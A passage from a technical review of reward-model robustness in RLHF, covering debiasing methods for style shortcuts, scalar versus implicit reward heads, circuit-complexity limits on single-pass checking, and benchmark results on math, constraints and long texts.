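Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, return to the style of the response, and measure during training how much each pair depends on it. Before training, fixed rules produce plainer versions of the winning response, with less formatting or padding and a more neutral tone. For code and mathematics, the rules must leave the numbers alone. During training, the current reward model scores the original and the plain version against the same loser. The method adds up the average change in the margin and a penalty for any case in which the plain version loses, and the pair's weight is

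weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

If a polished menu beats its rival by 1.5 points and its plain version still wins by 1.3, the sensitivity is the 0.2 change in margin, and the pair gets a weight of 0.8. If the plain version instead loses by 0.2, the margin changes by 1.7 and the weight drops to the minimum of 0.1. The plain versions are never training examples.

On Qwen3-4B, a small open model, Hard accuracy on RM-Bench rose from 41.3% to 50.0%, and on Qwen3-8B it rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. When the researchers computed all the sensitivities once, before training, Hard accuracy on the smaller model fell to 38.5%, below the original 41.3%, because the reward model had not learned the shortcuts that the method is supposed to detect. A pair's wording alone therefore does not determine whether the model will learn a shortcut from it.

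Another approach splits the model's hidden state and leaves the training pairs unchanged. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) divide this state into a "causal" part and a "non-causal" part, and the reward head uses only the causal part. A second head is trained to predict the preference from the non-causal part, while the backbone is trained to make that prediction fail. A further loss term makes the two parts together preserve the information in the original state.

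The objective does not guarantee the separation implied by the two parts' names. Both parts get their meaning from the preference labels, so if length predicts the label, pushing predictive information out of the second part could push length into the first. Another term counteracts this by limiting how much information the first part can hold. The paper reports less sensitivity to length and flattery, along with better accuracy on mathematics and dialogue, so the objective seems to move information in the intended direction in practice. But no training objective can distinguish a feature that causes a preference from one that merely accompanies it if the two always occur together in the data.

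The table compares the methods that have results on RM-Bench, giving each change in percentage points relative to the same model without the method. SteerRM, which Wang, Donoway and Murfet use as a comparison, needs no retraining. It finds internal features that respond to formatting and suppresses them while the reward model is scoring.

| Method and reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
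| Matrix reweighting, three targets, Gemma 2 9B | −14.0 | −1.5 | +14.2 |
| Matrix reweighting, fifteen targets, Gemma 2 9B | −5.6 | +0.6 | +10.2 |
| SteerRM, Tulu-3-8B-RM | −5.5 | −0.2 | +10.3 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | +3.8 | +8.7 |
| DynaCF, Qwen3-8B | +0.1 | +1.4 | +4.6 |

The backbones and training data differ, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. In all of them, though, Hard accuracy changes much more than Normal accuracy. SteerRM is the most telling case because it recovers 10 points without adding information or changing any parameters. The reward model's hidden state must therefore already have contained a better judgement of the content than its scores reflected. DynaCF improved Normal accuracy somewhat, but mostly through chat and safety. Its overall score for code on the smaller model rose by less than a point, and code had similarly failed to respond to reweighting.

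### The same pairs with a different output

So far the scalar head has escaped suspicion. Perhaps squeezing a response into one number encourages shortcuts, and a model that kept its ability to predict words would judge better. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, compared two designs that share the backbone, the pairs and the loss. One has a scalar head. The other, an implicit reward model, has no head for scoring and takes its reward from the probability that the language model gives to the response:

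reward = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

Direct preference optimisation, a common way of training a policy straight from preference pairs, produces a model of this kind. The reward comes from the words of the response, not from a verdict about it, so the model is not a generative judge.

The two designs learn differently from the same pair. With a fixed backbone, one training step on a scalar model changes the score of some new response by an amount proportional to

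h(new) · (h(chosen) − h(rejected))

where each h is the hidden state for a response. If the new response means much the same as the winner, its hidden state is likely to be close to the winner's, and its score goes up even if the two have no words in common.

An implicit model learns by making the winner's particular words more probable. The probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1, so the alternatives become less probable, including other ways of saying the same thing. Training on a winner that begins "I agree" can therefore lower the reward of "Yes, certainly".

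Razin and colleagues showed this with a simple test. They wrote four responses that agree with a statement and four that disagree, and trained scalar and implicit models to rank agreement higher. Both ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the scalar models stayed at 100% accuracy, while the implicit models were right about 2% of the time. The implicit models had learned to reward particular words, and they almost always ranked disagreement higher when the wording changed.

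The contrast is milder on ordinary data. The next table shows average accuracy in percent for six backbones of 1 to 8 billion parameters, all trained on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of preferences over chat responses.

| Test pairs | Scalar head | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as in training | 75.2 | 64.6 |
| Responses paraphrased or translated | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |

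The scalar models did better in the first two rows, so the scalar head seems to protect partly against one sort of surface pattern. They still lost 9 points when tested on new wording or another language. Liu and colleagues likewise find that discriminative models in particular remain unreliable on unfamiliar subjects, difficulty levels and formats of reasoning. In the last row the scalar models did worse, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason open. When Razin and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, both designs did about as badly as guessing on chat and code.

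They also tested an answer-only judge whose reward is the probability of "Yes". Their main conclusions about the scalar head also held for this judge. Giving the output as a word therefore does little to protect a judge trained on the same pairs.

A reasoning judge trained on the same labels has the same incentive, since an analysis that praises the detail leads to a verdict that matches the label whenever the more detailed response wins. Being able to do the sum can help such a judge, but that ability depends on computation rather than on the training pairs.

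The ordinary Gemma model's results on RM-Bench give a rough estimate of how much the training data and objective contribute to its errors. It ranked 58% of Hard pairs wrongly, compared with 29% of pairs with matched styles. About half of its errors on Hard pairs can therefore be attributed to style, and the methods above remove up to half of those. The other errors would have remained even if formatting had no effect on the model's scores. They could be due to training pairs that contained too little information about correctness, or to a backbone that cannot work out the answer in one pass.

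An experiment by Razin and colleagues suggests that the training pairs also cause much of the difficulty with logical constraints. Each prompt described a network of points and connections, and each response listed all the points in some order. Only the winning order was a Hamiltonian cycle, a round trip along existing connections that visits every point once. Both responses contained the same points, so length, tone and formatting could not separate them, which left only the constraint to learn. A scalar model with a backbone of just 1 billion parameters ranked 98.0% of the unseen pairs correctly.

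## What a fixed number of layers can check

Such a small model could rank 98% of those pairs correctly because each response already listed the points in order. The model only had to check that every two neighbours on the list shared a connection, rather than find a Hamiltonian cycle itself, which can take impractically long in a large graph. Each connection is a separate lookup, and a neural network can do all the lookups at the same time.

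In a forward pass, each layer updates all positions in parallel, but the layers run one after another. A backbone with 32 layers therefore performs 32 rounds of computation whether it reads a two-line reply or a twenty-page report. The longer text only adds parallel work within each round. Whether one pass can check a constraint therefore depends on how many steps must be done in sequence, which computer scientists study using circuit complexity theory.

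### Circuits of constant depth

A circuit is a network of gates, each of which turns true-or-false inputs into a true-or-false output. An AND gate outputs true if all its inputs are true, an OR gate if at least one is, and a MAJORITY gate if more than half are. A NOT gate reverses its single input. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. Its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output, which is the number of steps that must happen in sequence. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so theorists study how size and depth grow with the input length n in a family of circuits, one for each n.

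| Class | Gates | Depth as n grows | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC0 | NOT, and AND and OR with any number of inputs | constant | checking that every item on a list has passed |
| TC0 | the same, plus MAJORITY | constant | adding n numbers |
| NC1 | NOT, and AND and OR with two inputs | in proportion to log n | following five cups through n swaps |

In all three classes, the circuit's size may grow like a power of n, such as n², but not exponentially. Everything in TC0 is also in NC1, because a tree of two-input gates whose depth grows with log n can compute MAJORITY. Most complexity theorists believe that NC1 contains more than TC0, but nobody has proved it.

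*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys what transformers, the type of network behind nearly all language models, can compute in these terms. Its classifier is in effect a discriminative reward model that accepts a text if the score is high enough. If the number of layers is constant and each internal number has about log n bits, where n is the number of tokens in the text, the classifier can only decide problems in TC0. For a text of 2,048 tokens, log n is 11 bits, and models commonly use 16.

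The proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of constant depth. Attention needs MAJORITY gates because it averages over many positions. Stacking 32 such circuits gives a deeper circuit, but its depth still doesn't grow with the length of the text. The bound is essentially tight, because transformers can compute everything in TC0 if their vectors may get wider as texts get longer.

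The limit still applies when comparing two responses, since that takes only two passes and one comparison of numbers. It also applies to an answer-only judge, whose layers do the same fixed number of rounds of computation before it produces its label.

The result depends on the precision of the model's numbers. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the limit drops to AC0 if the numbers keep the same number of bits however long the text gets. No AC0 circuit can tell whether a long string contains an odd or an even number of ones, so a model with fixed precision cannot count once the text is long enough.

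### Adding up the menu

Adding n numbers is in TC0, so a single pass could check the dinner plan's budget. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives constructions that show roughly how. An attention head can average the values at all earlier positions that meet some condition, and the small network in each layer can multiply. For menu A, one head would average the six prices to get 10.5. A layer's network would multiply that by six, the number of dishes, to get 63, and the model would then compare 63 with the budget of 60.

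If sixty prices were scattered over several pages, the head would average sixty values instead of six, and the number of layers would stay the same. So if a discriminative model prefers the 63-dollar menu, its fixed depth is not the cause. The model may not have learned which numbers are prices, how to add them, or that the total matters.

Many other constraints can also be checked with a fixed number of layers. Checking a word limit or a required number of examples only takes counting. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) lists multiplication, division and sorting as problems that TC0 circuits can solve. These operations are enough to check percentages, unit prices and alphabetical lists.

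### Five cups

Suppose the prompt describes a series of swaps among five cups in a row, A B C D E, and asks for the final order.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
| positions 1 and 4 | D B C A E |
| positions 2 and 5 | D E C A B |
| positions 1 and 2 | E D C A B |
| positions 3 and 4 | E D A C B |

One response contains only "E D A C B" and another contains only "D A E C B". To rank them, a scorer has to work out the effect of all four swaps in the prompt. A harder prompt might contain a thousand swaps.

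Prices can be added in any order, but changing the order of the swaps usually changes the result. The swaps can still be grouped, so a network could combine the first with the second and the third with the fourth at the same time, then combine those results in pairs, and so on. Five cups have only 120 possible orders, so combining two rearrangements takes one lookup in a table of 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries. A thousand swaps need ten rounds of pairing, and a million need twenty. The depth grows with the logarithm of the number of swaps, which puts the problem in NC1.

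No one knows a constant-depth method, and there is good reason to think none exists. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that the problem is NC1-complete, meaning that a shallow circuit can translate any problem in NC1 into a series of rearrangements of five items. If constant depth were enough for the cups, it would be enough for every problem in NC1, and TC0 and NC1 would be the same class.

In Barrington's version, the task is to check whether the cups end up in their original order. Checking for a stated order is just as hard, because one can add the swaps that undo that order (at most four) and then check for the original order.

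Liu and Lee (2026) prove in *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* that following five or more identical cups in a video is NC1-complete. Two cups require only knowing whether the number of swaps is odd or even, which a TC0 circuit can compute. Constant-depth methods also exist for three and four cups.

Several more natural tasks are at least as hard. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) proves that following a chess game is NC1-complete when each move gives only the starting and target squares. Feng and colleagues show that a model with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate arithmetic with nested brackets or solve systems of linear equations unless TC0 equals NC1 or the model's width grows faster than any power of the input length. The arithmetic limit applies to long formulas with many layers of brackets, but not to long flat sums.

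### What written steps add

When a model writes a token, that token becomes part of the input, and the next pass starts again at the first layer with the result already available. A judge that writes down the order of the cups after each swap only has to apply one swap at a time to the latest order. Feng and colleagues say this increases the model's "effective depth" as the written solution gets longer. They construct a transformer with five layers and a fixed width that can evaluate nested arithmetic of any length this way, and one with four layers that can solve linear equations.

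How much power the steps add depends on their number. The next table combines results from the survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta and from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023).

| Written steps for an input of length n | What a transformer of fixed depth can decide |
|---|---|
| None | only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | still only problems in TC0 |
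| About n | anything that a machine with a fixed number of states can decide, including the cups |
| Any power of n | exactly the problems solvable in polynomial time |

The positive results in the lower rows assume slightly idealised attention and normalisation. Li and colleagues prove a similar result in a different way. They show that with T written steps, a transformer can simulate any circuit of T gates by computing one gate per step.

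The second row implies that a single pass could, in principle, do anything a judge can do by writing very little. For example, ten yes-or-no remarks have 1,024 possible combinations. A circuit could check all of them in parallel and keep the one the judge would have written.

Taking a vote among many short judgements doesn't help either. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman et al., 2025) studies the problem of deciding which of two points in a network is connected to a given third point. Under a standard assumption similar to TC0 ≠ NC1, a majority vote over polynomially many chains of thought of constant length does barely better than a coin toss, while one sufficiently long chain solves the problem.

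Written steps could also help simply because training on them gives the model more information. Li and colleagues separated the two effects by training small transformers from scratch on rearrangements of five items. One group learned only from final answers. A second was trained to predict the correct intermediate order at each position of the input, but couldn't write it down and use it. A third wrote the intermediate orders out, and only this group solved the task well. Accuracy in the other two groups mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing one of five numbers.

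The second group learned from the same intermediate results as the third, so it lacked only the extra computation. On sums modulo 7, which are in TC0, shallow models that received the intermediate results as labels did well at moderate lengths without writing anything. Richer labels were therefore enough for the sums but not for the rearrangements. The test was, if anything, slightly stricter for the third group. To save computation, the researchers gave the model a correct solution and counted a success only if it predicted every token from the preceding ones, whereas a model that writes its own solution can sometimes make a mistake and still reach the right answer.

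### When the response shows its work

A scorer that cannot write out steps may still benefit from steps already written in the response. Suppose the response gives the order of the cups after every swap, as in the table above. To check the third line, the scorer needs only the second line and the third swap. It can check the fourth line at the same time, because that check does not depend on whether the third line is right. The answer is correct if the first line follows from the starting order, each later line follows from the one before it, and the last line matches the stated answer. A response with a thousand lines needs a thousand of these checks, but no more layers than a response with four.

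*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) proves this for deductions in general. It represents a deduction as a path through a network whose points are intermediate conclusions and whose links are valid inferences. A proposed path can be checked in TC0 by looking up every link in parallel and combining the results with one AND gate. Constructing the path is much harder under standard assumptions. Razin and colleagues' model only had to check a path, because its input already listed the points.

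A model can check each line even though information in current backbones flows from left to right. By the end of a line, it has already processed the previous line and the relevant swap, so it can do the check there and pass the result to the last position. A process reward model could report each line's result separately.

So the limit on depth applies to steps that the response leaves out. Covering three swaps per line instead of one makes no difference in theory, because three is a fixed number. But if one line reads "after the remaining 900 swaps", the scorer has to work through those swaps itself. Some answers also have no natural list of steps. A response can prove that two towns are connected by naming the roads between them, but it can't do this when the answer is that no route exists.

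The proof assumes that each inference can be checked with a lookup, but real inferences are often harder to check. "The sauce will keep for three days" is a single step in a meal plan, but checking it takes knowledge and judgement. A trained scorer may also not check every line. Li and colleagues point out that once a model has the full written solution, predicting the final answer tests only whether it can do the last step. A scorer that learned to compare only the last two lines would miss a mistake in the second line if the rest of the solution followed correctly from it.

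A verifier must also learn to check steps reliably, and *Verify to Amplify* (2026) describes theoretical results on how many examples this takes. If the solutions always come from the same source, such as one fixed language model, the number of examples needed to locate the first error with high probability grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate verifiers. For a million candidates, that logarithm is about 20. But if the verifier must never accept a faulty solution to prompts of a certain kind, the number of examples can grow with the number of candidates itself. Reinforcement learning is closer to the second case, because the policy keeps changing and training pushes it towards whatever scores well.

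### More rounds without more text

A model can also gain depth by repeating computation on its hidden states, without having to turn intermediate results into words. A looped transformer sends the output of its layers back through the same layers. Coconut, a related method, feeds the final hidden state back in where the next token would normally go.

Xu and Sato (2026) show in *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* that the number of repeated passes needed can grow with the depth of a computation, while the number of written steps grows with its size. The difference arises because a loop can update many intermediate results at once, while a written solution adds one token at a time. For the cups, about log n loops are enough to track n swaps, so a thousand swaps take roughly ten loops, compared with a thousand written lines. More generally, logᵏ n loops can solve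 exactly the problems in TCᵏ, the class solved by circuits like those in TC0 but with depth proportional to logᵏ n. The same number of written steps can solve no problems outside TCᵏ⁻¹.

In principle, a discriminative model could loop this way and still output a single number. However, the comparison counts steps, not computation, and each loop reprocesses the entire text. The model may also need wider vectors for larger problems, because it has to hold many intermediate results at once. A model that writes out its steps can sample tokens at random, which in theory lets it estimate how many solutions a problem has in some cases where a deterministic loop probably cannot.

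*Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) uses a language model to read the events and adds a separate layer to track the exact state. It divides the work this way because a language model can usually interpret a single event, such as one swap, but has trouble combining many.

### From the theorems to trained models

These results apply as inputs grow without limit, but real prompts are finite. A network that completed one round of pairing per layer could follow a million swaps in twenty layers, and many backbones have more layers than that. The TC0 bound therefore can't explain why a particular model fails on thirty swaps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* makes the same point about its own test inputs. It also notes that trained models tend to learn shortcuts that work at training lengths and fail on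 longer inputs.

The theorems also concern perfect accuracy, and a scorer can be useful without it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that every rearrangement is either even or odd, depending on the number of swaps needed to produce it. After four swaps, the order must be even. Of the 119 wrong answers to the cup puzzle, 60 are odd, so a scorer that only counts swaps and checks whether the stated order is even can reject half of them. It would reject "E D A B C" but accept "D A E C B", which is also wrong.

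Most of the limits rest on the unproved assumption that TC0 and NC1 differ. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites bounds by Chen and colleagues that need no such assumption. These bounds depend on the number of attention heads, the width of the vectors and the number of bits per value, which together limit how much information a layer can move from one part of the text to another.

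Even when a solution exists within the available depth, training may not find it. Liu and Lee trained a small open model on 500 videos of shuffled cups, using only the final answer as the label. After 60 passes through the data, its loss was still at the level of guessing. They compare this with the difficulty of learning whether a count is odd or even. That problem is in TC0, but if a model misses one swap, it can infer nothing about the answer from the others, so training has no partial success to build on. A budget check is easier to learn in this respect, because each expensive dish makes it more likely that a menu is over budget, and a model that detects only a few of them already does better than chance.

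Written steps don't guarantee success either. Some of the strongest models Liu and Lee tested wrote plausible accounts of the swaps but misperceived which cups had moved. Gemini 3 Pro found the ball among three cups 34% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. A smaller model, Molmo2, reached 91% after brief training to write out the target's coordinates every half second before answering.

Some proofs also cover learning, but only for very simple models. Huang and colleagues prove that ordinary gradient-based training can teach a one-layer transformer to follow rearrangements by writing out its steps. The trained model can solve problems only a constant factor longer than those in training, unless it also trains on its own solutions to progressively longer problems.

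*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) analyses a model trained to find the end of a chain of links, with rewards only for the final answer, as in the training of some reasoning judges. If enough of the training problems start close to the end, the model learns to follow the chain one link at a time and can then solve longer problems than those it was trained on. Without those easy problems, its behaviour barely changes, even with training time exponential in the length of the chain.

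## How scalar models perform on logic, constraints and long texts

In theory, a single pass has enough depth to check a dinner budget. Several benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 offer evidence on whether trained scalar models actually make such checks. Each consists of prompts and responses whose ranking the researchers already know. Guessing gives 50% accuracy on pairs and 25% when one of four responses is right, so scores from the two formats aren't directly comparable. To interpret a score, readers also need to know who supplied the labels and whether the better responses tend to be longer.

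### Long mathematical solutions

Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Long-form RewardBench*, tested more than 20 reward models on responses of at least 200 tokens. One of the benchmark's five subsets contains 458 pairs of solutions to mathematics problems, some at olympiad level, with one correct and one incorrect solution in each pair. A rule-based check determined which solutions were correct, so the labels don't depend on a judge's preferences. The solutions average about 6,000 tokens, and the correct ones are only 5% longer on average than the incorrect ones.

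*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a smaller mathematics test of 183 questions that people had asked chatbots, on subjects from school geometry to college calculus. Each question comes with one correct answer and three wrong ones. The table gives the accuracy, in percent, of some of the models evaluated on both tests. Random guessing would score 50% on the long solutions and 25% on these questions.

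| Reward model | Kind | Long solutions | Users' questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.2 3B | scalar | 78.7 | 69.4 |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | 71.7 | 77.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct RM | scalar | 72.9 | 61.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct RM | scalar | 72.3 | 69.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | generative | 73.4 | 75.0 |
| Claude Opus 4 | generative | 80.1 | 74.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | generative | 90.2 | 85.2 |

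The generative judges do better on average, but the two groups overlap. In the main results of Huang and colleagues, sixteen scalar models score between 65.3% and 78.7% on the long solutions, and six generative judges score between 70.3% and 90.2%. GPT-4.1, at 78.4%, only matches the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model. With 458 pairs, chance can move a score by about 4 points in either direction. Chance may also partly explain why the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model beats the 8-billion-parameter one, since the order reverses on the users' questions.

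The paper attributes Gemini's score to chain of thought. It argues that scalar models, which lack it, "can only rely on statistical features" and are therefore limited to about 70%. A score of 78.7% is hard to reconcile with a firm limit. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of chain of thought, because Gemini 2.5 Flash has a different backbone, which may be better at mathematics, and it received both solutions at once. When it had to score each solution separately, as scalar models do, its accuracy fell from 90.2% to 64.9%. Huang and colleagues attribute such drops to ties, which the benchmark counts as errors and which scalar models almost never produce.

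The number of layers doesn't explain the scalar results well either. Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and the 8B version has 32. The reward models that Malik and colleagues built on them do equally well on the long solutions, though the larger one leads by 8 points on the users' questions. But their reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B, which has 28 layers and is known for its strength in mathematics, beat the 70-billion-parameter ones on the users' questions. A scalar model's accuracy in mathematics seems to depend heavily on what its backbone learned before reward training.

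### Rules that a program can check

For another part of RewardBench 2, Malik and colleagues added a rule such as "Answer without the letter u" to each of 160 prompts. For each prompt, a program identified one response that obeyed the rule and three that broke it. The researchers confirmed by hand that obeying the rule had not made the response worse in other ways.

This check needs very little depth, since a model can test every word at the same time. Yet most scalar models in the published results choose the right response only 35% to 50% of the time, while the same models score 62% to 77% on the users' mathematics questions. (A ban on a letter is harder than it looks for any language model, because the input consists of tokens and not letters.)

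Generative judges also struggle here. Claude Opus 4 scores 41.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 61.9%. A scalar model, Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B, scores highest at 66.3%, although with so few prompts its lead over Gemini could be chance. The same model did very well on the Hard pairs of RM-Bench.

A single pass is therefore enough to score well above the usual scalar model, so something else must be limiting most scalar models. Training data may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because the Skywork V2 model built on Qwen3-8B, from the same series and about the same size, scores only 50.0%.

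### Several constraints at once

Real requests often contain several conditions, and a program can check only some of them. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) contains 842 instructions with an average of 5.4 constraints each. These include counts and formats, but also content, style and the situation the text is meant for. Each instruction has about seven responses, all from a single language model, which keeps the writing style fairly constant.

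Annotators decided which constraints each response met, unless the source dataset supplied a program to check them. One response ranks above another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. The annotators also removed pairs in which the responses differed greatly in style or writing quality. The better response is longer in 49% of the remaining pairs, so a scorer gains no advantage by preferring longer responses.

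The benchmark compares a judge's ranking with this order using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse order. People scored 0.755, and the best language model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 0.609. None of the eight dedicated reward models reached 0.2.

Three of the eight models are generative rather than scalar, and they score between 0.020 and 0.072. Wen and colleagues list the other five as discriminative, but RewardBench 2 lists one of them, LMUnit (0.081), among its language-model judges. The remaining four score between 0.040 and 0.133. For a scalar model, a tau of 0.133 means ordering fewer than 60 in 100 pairs correctly.

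The comparison with people and Gemini-3-Pro is not quite fair, because both received a checklist of the constraints and judged them one at a time, while the reward models had to find the constraints in the instruction themselves. The researchers also had many of the general language models compare the responses in pairs without a checklist.

| Judge | Kind | With checklist | Without checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
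| Gemini-3-Flash | general model | 0.572 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini | general model | 0.519 | 0.456 |
| GLM-4.6 | general model | 0.422 | 0.270 |
| Qwen-3-32B | general model | 0.285 | 0.129 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | general model | 0.238 | 0.054 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | general model | 0.181 | 0.048 |
| Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B | scalar | – | 0.133 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct RM | scalar | – | 0.124 |
| RRM-32B | generative reward model | – | 0.072 |

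The checklist accounts for little of Gemini-3-Flash's lead over the best scalar model. It adds only 0.06 to Gemini's score, and Gemini leads by 0.38 without it. For the three weakest general models in the table, though, more than half of the score comes from the checklist.

Without a checklist, those three models do no better than Skywork's scalar model, although they have four to nine times as many parameters. Generating text is therefore not enough to do well on this test. The best judges are probably much more capable models in general. The benchmark includes no scalar model with a comparable backbone, so it can't show how much of the remaining gap comes from the scalar output and how much from the backbone.

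Without a checklist, turning off long chains of thought made little difference. Qwen-3-32B's score fell from 0.129 to 0.106, and GLM-4.6's fell from 0.270 to 0.253. With a checklist, GLM-4.6's score fell much further, from 0.422 to 0.284. Reasoning seems to help GLM-4.6 most when it has a checklist to follow.

Conflicts between the user and the system prompt, a standing instruction from the developer, also lower the scores. About a fifth of the instructions with a system prompt come from a collection in which the two often contradict each other and the correct response follows the system prompt. Skywork's model scores −0.489 on these instructions, so it usually prefers the response that follows the user. Most generative judges make the same mistake, including GLM-4.6 at −0.568. This differs from failing to check a constraint, because the judge may have processed both instructions but prioritized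 the wrong one. Leaving these cases out would raise Skywork's average to roughly 0.18, which is still low.

Skywork did poorly here but scored 66.3% in RewardBench 2. To pick the right response out of four that often, it must have got at least 66% of the individual comparisons right, and probably more. The closer match in style may explain some of the difference. IF-RewardBench also has many constraints that no program can check, so developers can't generate training pairs for them automatically.

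Generative judges are still unreliable when they work from a checklist. In *MCJudgeBench*, Lee, Koh and colleagues (2026) gave language models 141 responses and asked whether each response met, partly met or broke each of its constraints. Of the 653 constraints, 555 were met, so a judge that always answered "met" would be right 85.0% of the time. The most accurate judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right 85.8% of the time.

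Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it gives the three labels equal weight and counts both missed cases and false alarms. The best score was 0.637, from Claude Sonnet 4.6 with reasoning, compared with about 0.31 for always answering "yes". Reasoning raised macro-F1 by 0.02 to 0.05 for the four models that Lee and colleagues tested with and without it. The judges were weakest on partly met constraints, which they often accepted as met. A menu with five of the six requested dishes would be an example. The benchmark includes no scalar models.

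Judges differ less when they only have to choose the best response than when they have to rank them all. Wen and colleagues also gave 15 judges eight responses to each of 300 new instructions. The responses chosen by Skywork's scalar model met 81.7% of the constraints, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5-mini, the best judge. Llama 3.1 8B, whose pairwise judgements had a tau of exactly 0 on the main benchmark, chose responses that met 79.6%. If random choice would score about the same as Llama, Skywork's model improved on it by about 2 points and GPT-5-mini by about 6.

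Benchmark scores predict best-of-N results better than they predict reinforcement learning results. Across 113 reward models, Malik and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between a model's RewardBench 2 score and the quality of the response it chose from sixteen. But when they trained policies with 17 reward models, the reward models that scored between 49.8 and 68.5 produced about equally good policies, as long as the reward model and policy came from the same family and the training prompts were similar. Their evaluation covers general skills, so a policy could do well on it and still have learned to ignore constraints such as budgets.

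### Keeping to the request

Scalar models are much better at detecting that a response answers the wrong question. In the Focus subset of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one suitable response and three that miss its point because they were written for versions of the prompt that a language model had slightly changed. These three can be fluent and sensible, so a reader may see the fault only by comparing them with the original prompt. The leading scalar models choose the suitable response 87% to 98% of the time, compared with 80.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

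Wen and colleagues report a similar result on the adversarial part of LLMBar, an older benchmark that pairs a response following the instruction with a tempting one that doesn't. Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scores 88.1%, close to Gemini-3-Flash's 88.7%. LLMBar had been public for some time when Skywork released the model, so the developers may have tuned their data to tests like it.

These results count against the general claim that discriminative models miss global relations. Whether a response suits the request depends on the whole prompt and the whole response, but this is easy to detect because a wrong subject shows in almost every sentence. Going over a budget is harder to detect because the budget appears once in the prompt, and exceeding it by three dollars changes very little in the text.

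### Errors in long responses

The other four subsets of Long-form RewardBench cover question answering, answers based on retrieved documents, chat, and writing. The judge picks the best of four responses. Scalar models take most of the top places, and the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model ranks first overall with 74.9%, just ahead of GPT-4.1 with 74.6%.

That ranking is weak evidence about global consistency. To make the labels, GPT-4o wrote criteria for each prompt and scored the responses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro confirmed the winners. When GPT-4o later chose directly among the four responses, it agreed with the labels only 47% to 60% of the time, so the labels seem to depend a good deal on the procedure. The winners are also a third to a half longer than the losers on average, and many come from stronger models, so a scorer could do well by favoring length and polish without checking for consistency.

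The Skywork model ranks first because of question answering, where it scores 87.5% and no model outside its series scores above 61.1%. On the other four subsets, which include mathematics, the scalar model built on Llama 3.1 70B averages 77.4% and GPT-4.1 averages 76.9%. Without question answering, then, scalar models roughly match the best generative judges.

A separate test in the same paper avoids most of these problems by inserting a known error. Gemini 2.5 wrote responses to 100 instructions at eight lengths, from about 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The researchers inserted a false statement or a harmful phrase into one copy of a response, and a similar true statement or harmless phrase at the same place in another copy. The two copies therefore have nearly the same length, style and content. Varying the position and the length gave 7,200 pairs.

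This test covered only two models. GPT-4o became less accurate as responses grew longer, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. The scalar model, an earlier Skywork model on Llama 3.1 8B, was less affected by length, but it detected errors near the end more easily than earlier ones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this difference comes from training, because the two texts in a preference pair begin with the same prompt and differ only later. Distance may also matter, since information from an early sentence has to travel across thousands of tokens to affect the score.

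In another experiment, the researchers trained both kinds of model on preference pairs grouped by length. The scalar models judged long responses about equally well whichever group they trained on, while the generative models judged them better after training on longer texts.

Length alone therefore doesn't make a scalar model fail. But a false statement or a harmful phrase is a local error, which a model can often recognise from the sentence or the text around it. Finding a contradiction between page one and page nine requires comparing two passages that each look fine on their own. Huang and colleagues left their mathematics problems out of this test because an inserted error would have disrupted the reasoning around it.

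### Long documents in the prompt

Sometimes the prompt is long and the response is short, as when a user attaches a report and asks a question about it. A judge then has to compare the response with a passage that may be anywhere in the document. *LongRM* (Tang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of 1,900 such cases, with documents of up to 128,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. It reports that the accuracy of strong reward models drops below 50% once the document exceeds 4,000 tokens, but this finding comes from generative judges rather than scalar models.

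An appendix gives results for two scalar models. Averaged over all tasks, Skywork V2 on Llama 3.1 8B scores 50.1 and GRM-Llama3-8B scores 47.6, compared with 40.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 37.5 for guessing. On pairs alone, Skywork averages 73% over the seven subject areas and Gemini averages 59%.

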